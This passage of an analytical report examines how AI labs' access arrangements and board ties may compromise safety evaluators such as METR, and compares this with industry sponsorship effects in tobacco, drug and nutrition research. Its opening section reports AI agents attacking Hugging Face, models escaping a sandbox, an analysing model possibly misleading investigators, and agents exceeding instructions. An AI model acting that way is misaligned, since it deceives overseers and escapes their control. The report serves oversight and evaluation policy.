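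The investigators depended on OpenAI for both the evidence and the tool that analysed most of it. Nobody could have read all the transcripts in the time available, so they used about $400,000 worth of free credits to have OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them. About 5% of the agents in the attack had been copies of the same model. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that some of its analysis was deliberately misleading.

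OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* mentions that the outside assessment informed the company's own analysis. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking it was not part of their job, so their involvement was not an endorsement of it.

### Public disagreements with Anthropic

Anthropic has shared confidential material with METR for at least a year, so if dependence on labs had made METR timid, its reviews of Anthropic should show it. Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR warned at the time that its methods would not work against a developer that tried to game the review.

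In May 2026 METR reviewed a section of another risk report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too crude, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative answer. It also objected that Anthropic had missed the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

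METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and other evidence that had appeared since the model's release supported that conclusion. It expected Anthropic to revise the report, so it wrote a second review to match the changes. It also published the first review and recommended that people read that one, which let readers see what Anthropic had got wrong before METR's criticism led to improvements. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that METR did not consider whether Anthropic was right to keep so much of its evidence private.

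*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published on 20 October, disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers say that its comments did not change any of their conclusions. The right to veto can still affect a review if the writers soften their wording to avoid a veto, and nobody outside METR could tell whether that happened.

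METR had much better access for its next assessment, which examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of 2.5 full-time researchers into the company for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. METR called its access to internal data "unprecedented", but it did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models, as Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

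METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear goals. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a warning that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

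Anthropic explained the redactions by saying the material could help other developers go faster. This is a commercial reason, but it is also a safety reason for anyone who worries about AI research speeding up. METR had the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted evidence, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. But readers could not examine the redacted evidence and disagree with METR's interpretation. METR says much of that evidence has several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to put it together, so other experts might have read it differently.

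On the same day, METR published a review of what Anthropic had told the public in August about the risks of automated research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

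In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's judgment that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

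This is the best example of what access can do, because only someone who had read both versions could have noticed the difference. It also suggests that access had not silenced METR, though how strongly is less clear. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may have been glad to hear that its models were improving twice as fast. METR's criticism that Anthropic's public report had understated a danger was more embarrassing, but in both May and November METR accepted that the risk was low. A harder test would come if METR told the public that a model was too dangerous to use, the lab disagreed, and METR then asked for access again the following year.

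The terms of these projects varied a lot, even at the same company.

| Project | What the outsiders could see | The company's power over the result |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Internal models and non-public information at four companies | Could withhold its own information or leave silently; no veto |
| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board | Could redact anything non-public except the general scope and terms |
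| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact; did neither |
| Assessment of research acceleration, November 2026 | Internal data and about 15 interviews over 11 weeks | Could redact anything non-public; redacted most of the key evidence |

### What a seat could add

A nonprofit does not need a lab employee on its board to get access. The published terms of these projects don't mention a board seat. Even if METR had a director from a lab, one company's employee could hardly explain why four competing labs gave it access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and mentions early talks with Hugging Face.

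A board seat might even make access harder to get. Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate, and an Anthropic executive almost certainly owns Anthropic shares. If Anthropic applied this standard to an evaluator's directors as well as its staff, putting such an executive on the board would disqualify the evaluator from the access the executive was supposed to bring.

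It is harder to judge whether a board seat can give a nonprofit better access than it would have had anyway. Dario Amodei sat on CAIF's board for more than three years, and the charity's accounts contain no sign that it got special use of Anthropic's models. But CAIF mostly gives grants to academics and may never have asked for it. Nobody has compared similar evaluators with and without a director from a lab, and there may be too few evaluators to do so.

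Bad publicity and a political promise seem to have done more in two months to improve the terms of access than a friendly director could have. Syzov (2026), in a report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, links Anthropic's offer of wider access in October 2026 to a run of incidents since late August in which AI agents had gone beyond their instructions. Amodei had promised in September to let evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

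Personal contacts probably help too. METR's staff includes former employees of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Frontier Risk Report drew on a separate joint project that an Anthropic employee had started. Supporters of board ties are therefore right that a sympathetic insider can help a nonprofit get access, but this one did so as an Anthropic employee, with no vote on METR's budget or its next chief executive.

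The public also learns less from access through a board member than from access under an agreement. If a lab employee tells fellow directors something in confidence, the nonprofit's staff cannot publish or even cite what they learn from it. Under METR's agreements, the company still decides what stays secret, but METR can publish the rest and warn readers when something important is missing.

Opponents of board ties are right that access creates dependence even without a board seat. The best evidence is METR's own account of how it designed the Frontier Risk Report. Gyges makes a harsher argument, that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

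Gyges wrote in September, a month before Anthropic announced its new terms. Syzov reports that these terms give six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk teams use. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can ask for redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but may not reveal what was removed.

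The new terms are much better than a right to redact anything non-public. Anthropic still had that broader right in the November assessment, which had begun in August, so the assessment is weak evidence of how the new terms will work. The new terms also do not resolve Gyges's main objection, because a company that grants access voluntarily can stop granting it.

Refusing board ties therefore does not guarantee a nonprofit's independence, because a lab that supplies it with models and data can still put pressure on it from outside. Refusal does keep the lab's employee out of the decision about how to respond. If a lab threatened to cut off an evaluator's access over a harsh report, the evaluator's board would have to choose between the report and the access. A director from that lab would take part in that decision or, under a recusal rule, step out for it while remaining on the board.

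### Whether law could replace goodwill

Amodei compared evaluators inside labs with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Bank supervisors work for a public authority, and a bank cannot remove them because it dislikes their conclusions. METR's researchers lack that protection because they work at Anthropic at the company's invitation.

Amodei seems to accept that voluntary promises will not be enough. In November 2026 he outlined a law that would require frontier labs to accept embedded evaluators, outside testing and risk assessments. Such a law could stop a lab from ending the arrangement. Its value to evaluators would depend on who chose them, who paid them and what they could publish. For example, if each lab could still pick its evaluators from an approved list, a critical evaluator might lose the work while keeping all its legal rights.

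Anthropic's earlier attempt at legislation made some critics suspicious. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought a leaked draft of its federal bill was "not clearly superior to passing nothing", because it would have overridden so much state law. Amodei answered critics of the company's record partly by pointing to its support for SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, at a time when regulation was unpopular. A federal right of access would be less useful if it came with a ban on stronger state rules.

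State laws currently give evaluators little. California requires the largest developers to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, but does not make them involve any. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law did not even require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack to the state. Illinois will go further when compulsory audits begin in 2028, but those audits will check whether a company has complied with the law, which is a narrower job than METR's. An auditor could confirm that Anthropic had published a risk report on time without asking whether "not yet by a factor of 2" was a fair summary of what the company believed.

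The European Union comes closest to a legal right of access. The July 2025 version of its code of practice for general-purpose AI commits companies that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models. Companies are exempt if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have looked for a suitable evaluator and not found one. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign.

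The AI Act itself is stronger than the code. It lets the European Commission demand access to these models and evaluate them, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. Those experts do not need the lab's goodwill, because the Commission can fine a lab that refuses. METR already has a contract to help the European AI Office assess the risk of losing control of AI, so a nonprofit could plausibly move from advising the regulator to doing evaluations for it. It would then answer to the Commission, which might publish less than METR does now.

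Even evaluators with a legal right to see every document at a lab would have to use judgment in interpreting them. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written a month after the Hugging Face investigation, Cotra (2026) argues that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies do not make standard safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Because the public would have to trust the evaluators' judgment, Cotra wants the evidence itself to be public. Laws could require labs to publish more of it, which would also help the many nonprofits that labs are unlikely ever to invite inside.

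## How industry sponsorship changes findings in tobacco, drug and food research

People with ties to an industry may interpret the same public evidence differently from people without them. The best measurements of this come from medicine and nutrition. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes hundreds of comparisons published since the mid-1990s. Typically, researchers collect the trials in one area of medicine, separate the company-funded ones from the rest, and count how often each group favours the company's product. The difference between the two rates is the sponsorship effect.

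Nearly all of these comparisons cover study grants or payments to researchers, so they do not measure the effect of a board seat. But they can show whether, and roughly how often, careful people reach different findings when they have a stake in the result.

### Relative risk and odds ratio

Papers report the sponsorship effect in two ways that are easy to confuse. One is the relative risk, which is the percentage of company-funded studies that favour a drug divided by the percentage of other studies that do. If 90 of 100 company-funded studies favour the drug and 60 of 100 other studies do, the relative risk is 90% divided by 60%, or 1.5. A value of 1 would mean that the groups did not differ.

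The odds ratio instead uses the number of favourable studies divided by the number of unfavourable ones. These odds are 90 to 10, or 9, in the company's group and 60 to 40, or 1.5, in the other group. Dividing 9 by 1.5 gives an odds ratio of 6, while the relative risk for the same 200 studies is 1.5. A journalist who mistook the odds ratio for the relative risk would write that company-funded studies were six times as likely to favour the drug, which is impossible because six times 60% is 360%.

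The odds ratio and the relative risk are almost equal when an outcome is rare. If 2% of one group and 1% of the other favoured the drug, the relative risk would be 2 and the odds ratio 2.02. But favourable findings are common in medical journals, so odds ratios in this field are usually much larger than the relative risks.

Most papers add a 95% confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. If the interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference. Small samples produce wide intervals.

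### Passive smoking

In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero of the University of California tried to explain why review articles, which summarise existing studies, disagreed about whether passive smoking was harmful. They found 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Of the reviews whose authors had tobacco industry affiliations, 94% concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13% of the other reviews.

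Barnes and Bero also recorded each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, but none of these explained the reviews' conclusions once they controlled for the authors' affiliations. The odds ratio for affiliation was 88.4 (confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5).

The British Medical Journal news item *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* makes the mistake described above when it calls affiliated authors "88 times more likely" to find no harm. The ratio of 94% to 13% is about seven, which is still very large. The confidence interval is so wide because nearly all the affiliated authors found no harm, which left very few exceptions from which to estimate the odds.

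This study is unusually persuasive because the reviewers on both sides could read the same research, so nobody can explain the gap by saying that tobacco companies had funded better experiments. Later research also settled the question, so it is clear which group was wrong. Most comparisons of this kind show only that two groups of studies differ.

The study cannot show whether the affiliations changed anyone's mind. Some of the affiliated reviewers may have doubted the danger before they met anyone from the industry. Readers who relied on their reviews would have been misinformed either way, often without warning, since three quarters of the articles did not disclose who had funded the work.

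### Drugs and medical devices

Tobacco is an extreme case because the companies sold a product that harmed its users and set out to hide the harm, whereas drug companies sell many products that work. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* is the main measurement of how findings in drug research vary with sponsorship. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues updated it in 2017 for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. They combined comparisons from 75 earlier papers, which together covered more than 8,000 trials.

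Manufacturer-sponsored studies were more likely than other studies to find that the product worked (relative risk 1.27, confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). Their conclusions, meaning the researchers' interpretation of the results, were also more likely to be favourable (relative risk 1.34, confidence interval 1.19 to 1.51).

If 60% of independent trials favoured a drug, a relative risk of 1.27 would mean that 76% of the manufacturer's trials did. Even if distortion explained the whole gap, about four in five of the manufacturer's favourable results would have been favourable under another funder. Company funding alone is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a trial, but a doctor who reads dozens of such trials will overrate the drugs.

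Most of the difference between sponsored and other studies is already in the results, since the relative risk of 1.27 for favorable results is not far below the 1.34 for favorable conclusions. The write-up seems to add some more. In six papers that checked whether conclusions matched results, Lundh and colleagues found agreement less often in sponsored studies, with a relative risk of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98). They had only four papers on harmful side effects, and the interval of 0.64 to 2.93 was too wide to support any claim. They rated the evidence on whether products worked as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

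Sponsored trials did not look worse than other trials on the standard measures of quality. Lundh and colleagues found no difference in how the two groups randomly assigned patients to treatments, kept track of them or selected outcomes to report. Sponsored trials were better at blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who is getting which treatment. A reader using the usual checklist would therefore have trusted the sponsored trials slightly more. Bero, who also worked on this review, complained to Medical Xpress (2017) that no standard checklist counted industry sponsorship as a risk of bias.

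Older estimates look much bigger, mostly because of the choice of statistic. Bekelman and colleagues, in *Scope and impact of financial conflicts of interest in biomedical research* (2003), combined eight articles that had evaluated 1,140 studies and reported an odds ratio of 3.60 (2.63 to 4.91) for conclusions that favoured industry. If 60% of independent studies favour industry, that odds ratio implies that 84% of sponsored ones do, a relative risk of about 1.4. The effect probably did not shrink between 2003 and 2017.

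*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, a newer comparison, covers 409 influential trials that all had some industry funding. Results favoured the company's treatment in 92% of trials funded only by companies and 80% of trials where companies shared the cost with others. The odds ratio of 2.9 (1.5 to 5.4) again makes the difference look larger than the relative risk does, which is only about 1.15.

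The effect does not appear everywhere. In surgery, *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 earlier studies, of which five found an association and six did not. Only two had searched for trials systematically. More recently, *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials* examined 178 hand surgery trials and found no link between conflicts of interest and results that favoured the funder. A sample of that size could easily miss an effect as small as the one in the Cochrane review, so these findings do not contradict it, but they do mean that nobody should assume the same figure for every field.

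### Payments to the researchers themselves

A lab employee's tie on a nonprofit's board is more like consulting fees or shares, which go to a person, than a grant, which goes to an institution. In *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes*, Ahn, Woodbridge and colleagues (2017) tried to separate these two kinds of tie in a random sample of 195 drug trials published in 2013.

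The researchers checked whether each trial's first and last authors, who usually make the main decisions, had received anything of value from the drug's manufacturer, including consulting and speaking fees, jobs, shares, travel and patents. Besides the authors' own declarations, they searched the authors' other papers, Google, a database of drug company payments and the US Patent Office. In 132 of the trials, at least one of these authors had a tie.

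Results favoured the drug in 103 (78%) of the 132 trials in which a lead author had a tie, and in 33 (52%) of the 63 trials without ties. Favourable results were therefore about one and a half times as common in trials with ties. After adjusting for who had funded the trial, Ahn and colleagues reported an odds ratio of 3.57 (1.7 to 7.7) for a favourable result. The ratio was similar, at 3.37 (1.4 to 7.9), when they also adjusted for the trial's size, phase, design and other features.

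Lundh and Bero point out in *The ties that bind*, an editorial on the study, that the adjustment does not fully separate the effect of lead authors' personal ties from that of industry funding, because the two often go together. Lead authors had ties in 84% of industry-funded trials and 31% of the others. Lundh and Bero add that earlier research on trial authors' personal ties had given conflicting answers.

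For board ties, the most relevant trials are those in which an author had a personal tie to industry but industry did not fund the work. Ahn and colleagues had too few such trials for a precise estimate. Counting only declared ties, they calculated an odds ratio of 2.53 for trials without industry funding, with a confidence interval of 0.42 to 15. Personal ties might therefore have a large effect or no effect when no company pays for the research.

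Personal ties may have more effect when people summarise evidence than when they produce it. A second Cochrane review compared systematic reviews with and without financial conflicts of interest. Systematic reviews collect all the studies on a question by a fixed method. Across seven studies, reviews with conflicts were about twice as likely to reach conclusions that favoured the treatment, with a relative risk of 1.98 (1.26 to 3.11). Two studies that looked at the reviews' numerical results found no evidence of a difference, so reviewers with conflicts apparently reported similar numbers but described them more favourably. Passive smoking fits this pattern, since reviewers could reach very different conclusions without altering the evidence.

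### Soft drinks, juice and milk

Food companies fund research on products already on sale, often to defend them. In *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles* (2007), Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues examined 206 articles on the health effects of soft drinks, juice and milk. Two of them judged whether each conclusion favoured the drink, after a colleague had removed the names of the authors, journal and sponsor from the text. Another classified the sponsors without seeing the conclusions. This was a sensible precaution because he worked for the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group that often criticises food companies.

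Only 111 of the articles named a sponsor. None of the experiments paid for entirely by industry reached an unfavourable conclusion, compared with 37% of those with no industry money, but this comparison included only 35 experiments. Across all types of article, the odds of a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion were 7.61 times as high with full industry funding as with none (confidence interval 1.27 to 45.73).

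Lesser and colleagues themselves wrote that industry-funded articles were "four to eight times more likely" to suit the sponsor, which again treats odds as if they were percentages. The blog U.S. Food Policy (2007) published the percentages from a table in the paper. Of 22 articles whose sponsors sold the drink, 64% were favourable, compared with 46% of 52 articles without industry money, so the sponsored articles were about 1.4 times as likely to be favourable. The odds ratio is much higher partly because Lesser and colleagues left neutral articles out of it.

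*Nutrition data follow sponsorship*, by Womack, reports two objections to the analysis by Lesser and colleagues. The first was that they had not compared the quality of the studies, which they admitted they could not do because the articles were too varied. The second was that they had classed the US Department of Agriculture as associated with industry, because it helps to promote some foods, and so left the research it funded out of the main comparison. The nutrition scientist David Klurfeld argued that the department's research arm promotes no food and judges outside grants much as the National Institutes of Health does. If he was right, the comparison left out some independent studies.

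Nine years later, in *Association of Industry Sponsorship With Outcomes of Nutrition Studies* (2016), Chartres and colleagues combined all the comparisons they could find. Eight reports, covering 340 studies, compared the studies' conclusions. Industry-sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions more often (relative risk 1.31), but the confidence interval of 0.99 to 1.72 just includes 1. Chartres and colleagues therefore wrote that their findings "suggest but do not establish" an association.

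That caution is correct, but it isn't evidence that food research has no problem. The food estimate of 1.31 is almost identical to Cochrane's 1.34 for drugs, and its confidence interval is wider because it rests on far fewer studies. There was very little evidence on whether sponsorship affected results, as opposed to conclusions. Two reports found no link between sponsorship and statistical significance, while a third found that industry-sponsored studies reported smaller effects of soft drinks on calorie intake and body weight.

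Small samples can also make an effect look very large. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* compares reviews of artificially sweetened drinks and body weight. Three of the four reviews sponsored by sweetener companies were favourable, compared with one of the 23 without industry sponsors, which gives a relative risk of 17.25 (2.34 to 127.29). If one more of those 23 reviews had been favourable, the relative risk would have halved.

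Industry money is also less common in some areas of nutrition research than people often assume. *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?*, a recent review of 500 studies, reports that 78 declared funding, staff or some other tie to the meat industry, and that the reviewers could not tell whether another 99 had such ties. About half of the 500 studies concluded that eating meat in certain amounts was bad for health and only a fifth were favourable, so the literature as a whole did not favour the industry, whatever effect its money had on individual studies.

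The table shows how far the published odds ratios exceed the relative risks calculated from the plain percentages. The two do not match exactly, because most of the odds ratios also adjust for other factors.

| Comparison | Favourable to industry, with the tie | Favourable to industry, without it | Relative risk from these percentages | Published odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes and Bero: authors' tobacco affiliations | 94% | 13% | About 7 | 88.4 |
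| Ahn and colleagues: lead authors' ties to the drug's manufacturer | 78% | 52% | 1.5 | 3.57 |
| Lesser and colleagues: industry funding of drinks research | 64% | 46% | 1.4 | 7.61 |
| *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*: companies as only funders, compared with shared funding | 92% | 80% | 1.15 | 2.9 |

### The sugar documents

Internal documents can reveal exchanges between a company and its scientists that statistics cannot. In 2016 Cristin Kearns and two colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, published an analysis of documents from the Sugar Research Foundation, a trade body. The foundation had paid nutrition scientists at Harvard to write a review on diet and heart disease, which the New England Journal of Medicine published in 1967. The foundation set the review's objective and received drafts, but the article mentioned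 none of this. The review played down the evidence against sugar and blamed fat and cholesterol.

Kearns and colleagues argued that the Harvard scientists had used a double standard when they criticised the studies that linked sugar to heart disease. Many newspapers went further and reported that the sugar industry had shifted the focus of dietary advice to fat for a generation.

Two historians of public health, David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer, challenged this account in the journal Science in 2018. "There was no 'smoking gun,'" they wrote, as quoted by Oppenheimer's own institution in CUNY School of Public Health's *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018). The Harvard team had just finished a major study that supported its long-held view that saturated fat was the main danger in the diet and sugar mattered little. The dairy industry had helped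 pay for that study, so the team had already shown it would publish findings that a sponsor probably disliked. The American Heart Association was also telling people to eat less saturated fat before the sugar review came out.

The two sides then argued on the journal's letters page. In *The sugar industry's influence on policy* (Kearns, Schmidt and Apollonio, 2018), the original researchers denied ever concluding that the review had changed the course of policy. Johns and Oppenheimer answered with quotations from press interviews, including a remark that the review had helped "derail the discussion about sugar for decades". They also pointed out that reviews in the 1960s commonly mixed evidence with expert opinion, and that nobody had shown the Harvard review would have been different without the sugar money.

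The historians are right that the documents do not show scientists changing their minds for money. But they also say that the Harvard team's existing views on fat and sugar attracted the sugar industry, which is what Bak-Coleman and colleagues call industrial selection. It remains uncertain whether the team would have written the same review without the industry's money, and whether the review affected what Americans ate.

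In a second paper, from 2017, Kearns and colleagues reported that in the 1970s the sugar foundation stopped funding a project after early results strengthened the case against sugar. The results concerned triglycerides, fats in the blood that later research linked to heart disease. The foundation did not disclose them. The scientists' sincere beliefs cannot explain this episode, because the sponsor made the decision. Johns and Oppenheimer did not discuss it in their reply.

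### How a sound study can favour its sponsor

A trial can follow every rule and still favour its sponsor, because most of the rules apply only after someone has chosen what to test. In Lesser's sample, every article funded entirely by industry concerned a drink that the sponsor sold or competed with, so researchers studying questions with no commercial value had to find funding elsewhere.

The next choice is the comparator, the treatment a trial tests the new drug against. A placebo is usually easier to beat than the best existing drug, and a rival drug is easier to beat at a low dose. These trials accurately measure the comparison they make, but a placebo trial doesn't show whether the new drug is better than a good treatment a patient already has. Some companies instead run "non-inferiority" trials, which are designed only to show that a drug is not much worse than its rival. Lead authors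 had ties to the manufacturer in 95% of the non-inferiority trials that Ahn and colleagues examined, compared with 64% of the trials designed to show that a drug was better.

Researchers then choose which outcomes to measure. A company may prefer to measure blood pressure, which changes within weeks, because finding out whether patients live longer may take years. But a drug can lower blood pressure without saving any lives. Measuring several outcomes also makes it more likely that at least one will appear to improve by chance. A useless drug with a 5% chance of appearing to work on any one outcome has a 23% chance of appearing to work on at least one of five unrelated outcomes.

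These choices probably don't explain everything. Ahn and colleagues adjusted for whether a trial used a placebo and whether it measured health directly, and the odds ratio hardly changed. But their categories were too broad to distinguish trials that compared a drug with a fair dose of a rival from trials that used too low a dose.

Some influence is more direct. Ahn and colleagues cite a 2002 survey of 3,247 scientists funded by the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. Of these, 15.5% admitted changing a study's design, methods or results under pressure from a funder. That figure includes pressure from funders of every kind, not just companies.

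Companies can also decide what to publish. Suppose a company runs 20 honest trials of a useless drug. On average, one will seem to succeed by chance, and if the company publishes only that one, readers will find nothing wrong with it. Bekelman and colleagues found that industry sponsorship was associated with restrictions on publication and data sharing. The US government set up a public trial registry partly to prevent such gaps, but Ahn and colleagues wrote in 2017 that publication rates were still low even for registered trials. They also noted that small university trials with disappointing results may go unpublished because journal editors find them dull, so missing papers could distort the evidence from both companies and universities.

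The last opportunity comes in the write-up, when authors can describe a small benefit as promising or leave a failed outcome until the last paragraph. Of all these routes, only this one is easy for a reader to check, by comparing the conclusions with the tables. Checklists of study quality cover the middle of the process, where researchers assign patients and record what happens to them. They barely address whether the question was worth asking or what happened to unpublished trials, which is probably why Lundh and colleagues could not explain the sponsorship effect with them.

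### Other explanations for the effect

Companies may be good at choosing what to fund. A drug company spends years on a compound before it pays for a large trial, and drops the ones that look weak. Its trials should therefore succeed more often than those of a university testing an old drug for a new use. If so, part of the relative risk of 1.27 reflects good judgement rather than misleading research.

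Companies tend to test only their most promising drugs on people, which probably accounts for some of the effect in drug trials, though no one has shown how much. It does not explain why the conclusions of sponsored trials match their results less often, since a company with a good drug has no need to exaggerate. It explains even less about reviews, whose authors choose among existing studies. It also does not fit soft drink research, because companies do not develop hundreds of drinks and test only the healthiest on people, although they can still choose questions that they expect to have favorable answers.

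More generally, all these studies are observational. A proper experiment would assign sponsors to trials at random, and companies would never agree to that, so researchers adjust for the differences they can measure. Ahn and colleagues could not measure how promising each drug had looked beforehand. If companies hire the leading experts as consultants, and they get to test the most promising drugs, personal ties and good results would go together even if the ties influenced nobody. Ahn and colleagues therefore said their data could not establish a cause. Lundh and colleagues, however, wrote that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, which goes somewhat beyond what such comparisons can prove.

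People who study the sponsorship effect have interests too. Bero helped write the tobacco study, the Cochrane review of sponsorship and the editorial on Ahn's paper, and someone with that record might be disappointed to find no effect. But Bero also co-wrote the meta-analysis on food, which reported a result just short of statistical significance without overstating it.

Some object that it is unfair to single out money, because everyone is biased. Scientists become attached to their theories, want promotion and have political opinions. Lesser and colleagues agreed, but argued that such biases tend to cancel out over time because scientists also build careers by challenging each other's theories, whereas company money pushes in the same direction year after year. They cited a study by Kjaergard and Als-Nielsen in which financial interests were associated with favourable conclusions in clinical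 trials and other competing interests were not.

Scientists' biases cancel out across a field only if the scientists disagree with each other. In the 1960s, many influential nutrition experts believed that fat was the main danger, and a bias that widely shared does not cancel out. Safety nonprofits draw many of their staff and donors from one movement, so their errors may well run in the same direction even without funding from AI labs.

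## What happened when industry people helped to govern research and advocacy bodies

Grants and fees are easier to study than board seats, because researchers can count favourable trials but can seldom tell which board decisions an industry member influenced.

Lawsuits, leaks and freedom of information requests have opened the files of several bodies that industry people founded, funded or helped to govern. These bodies are not a fair sample, because lawyers and journalists look for documents where they already suspect something, so the cases can show how influence worked but not how often it happens.

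### The Council for Tobacco Research

In 1954, tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which later became the Council for Tobacco Research. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, its founders were the chief executives of the biggest American tobacco companies and John W. Hill, the head of a powerful public relations firm. Hill convinced the executives that it was better to support science than to shun it, because they could use research to amplify sceptics and reassure smokers.

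In newspaper advertisements that January, the companies promised the public an advisory board of scientists "disinterested in the cigarette industry", and they recruited respected academics for it. The board reviewed ordinary grant applications, but the companies' lawyers also picked "special projects" that did not need its approval. The board therefore controlled only part of the funding.

The council argued that independent scientists awarded its grants and that recipients could publish whatever they found. This was true of many grants. This independence also made the council more useful to the companies, because a jury would have been less impressed by grants that lawyers had openly chosen.

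*Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* reports that in 1954 the council hired Robert Hockett, the first scientific director of the Sugar Research Foundation, as its associate scientific director. He could then share the sugar industry's methods of influencing science, though the council may simply have wanted someone who had done the job before.

Tobacco lawyers were closely involved with the science for decades, both at the council and elsewhere. In the early 1990s, a Philip Morris scientist was building a relationship with a research institute in Bangkok. *A Good Personal Scientific Relationship* describes his letters about it to Tony Andrade, a lawyer on loan to the company from Shook, Hardy & Bacon. He told Andrade that he planned to attend a science congress in Thailand, and reported afterwards that it had been an excellent place to meet Thai scientists who could be useful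 later. A scientist would normally report this to a head of research, so his letters to a lawyer suggest that the company saw friendships with scientists partly as a legal asset.

The council and two similar bodies closed under the 1998 settlement between tobacco companies and American states. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* adds that a 2006 federal court ruling barred American tobacco companies from re-creating any of them in form or function.

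### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

In 2017 Philip Morris International launched the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World as a formally independent charity. The company promised it $80 million a year for 12 years, almost $1 billion in total, according to *Heated tobacco products*. The foundation's stated goal was to end smoking worldwide. Philip Morris was then bringing out devices that heat tobacco instead of burning it, and the foundation promoted these as a less harmful alternative to cigarettes.

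The foundation's president, Derek Yach, had been a senior official at the World Health Organization (WHO). According to *Where There's Smoke, There's Fire*, a study of news coverage, he appointed the board members, who each received $50,000 a year. Board members who owe their seats and pay to the president are less likely to dismiss him. The foundation's governing documents also made Philip Morris's funding depend on work towards the stated goals, which matched the company's own plans, so the company could influence the foundation without having an employee on its board.

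The foundation answered critics by pointing to its formal independence and its purpose. It said its grants paid for medical, agricultural and scientific research to end smoking and to deal with the effects of falling demand for tobacco. *Public health round-up* reports that it wrote to the WHO's executive board proposing that they work together. The WHO refused and advised governments to refuse too. The deans of 17 schools of public health in the United States and Canada had already said they would not collaborate with the foundation because they regarded its money as tobacco money.

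Legg, Clift and Gilmore (2023), in *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs*, followed the foundation for four years and found "marked similarities" with earlier corporate attempts to influence science, including research that suited the tobacco industry. They started with a list of tactics that companies had used before and looked for examples of each. That kind of search will probably find some matches at any organisation with a strong point of view, and they did not run it on a health charity without company money for comparison. But unlike most health charities, the foundation depended on a cigarette maker for its income.

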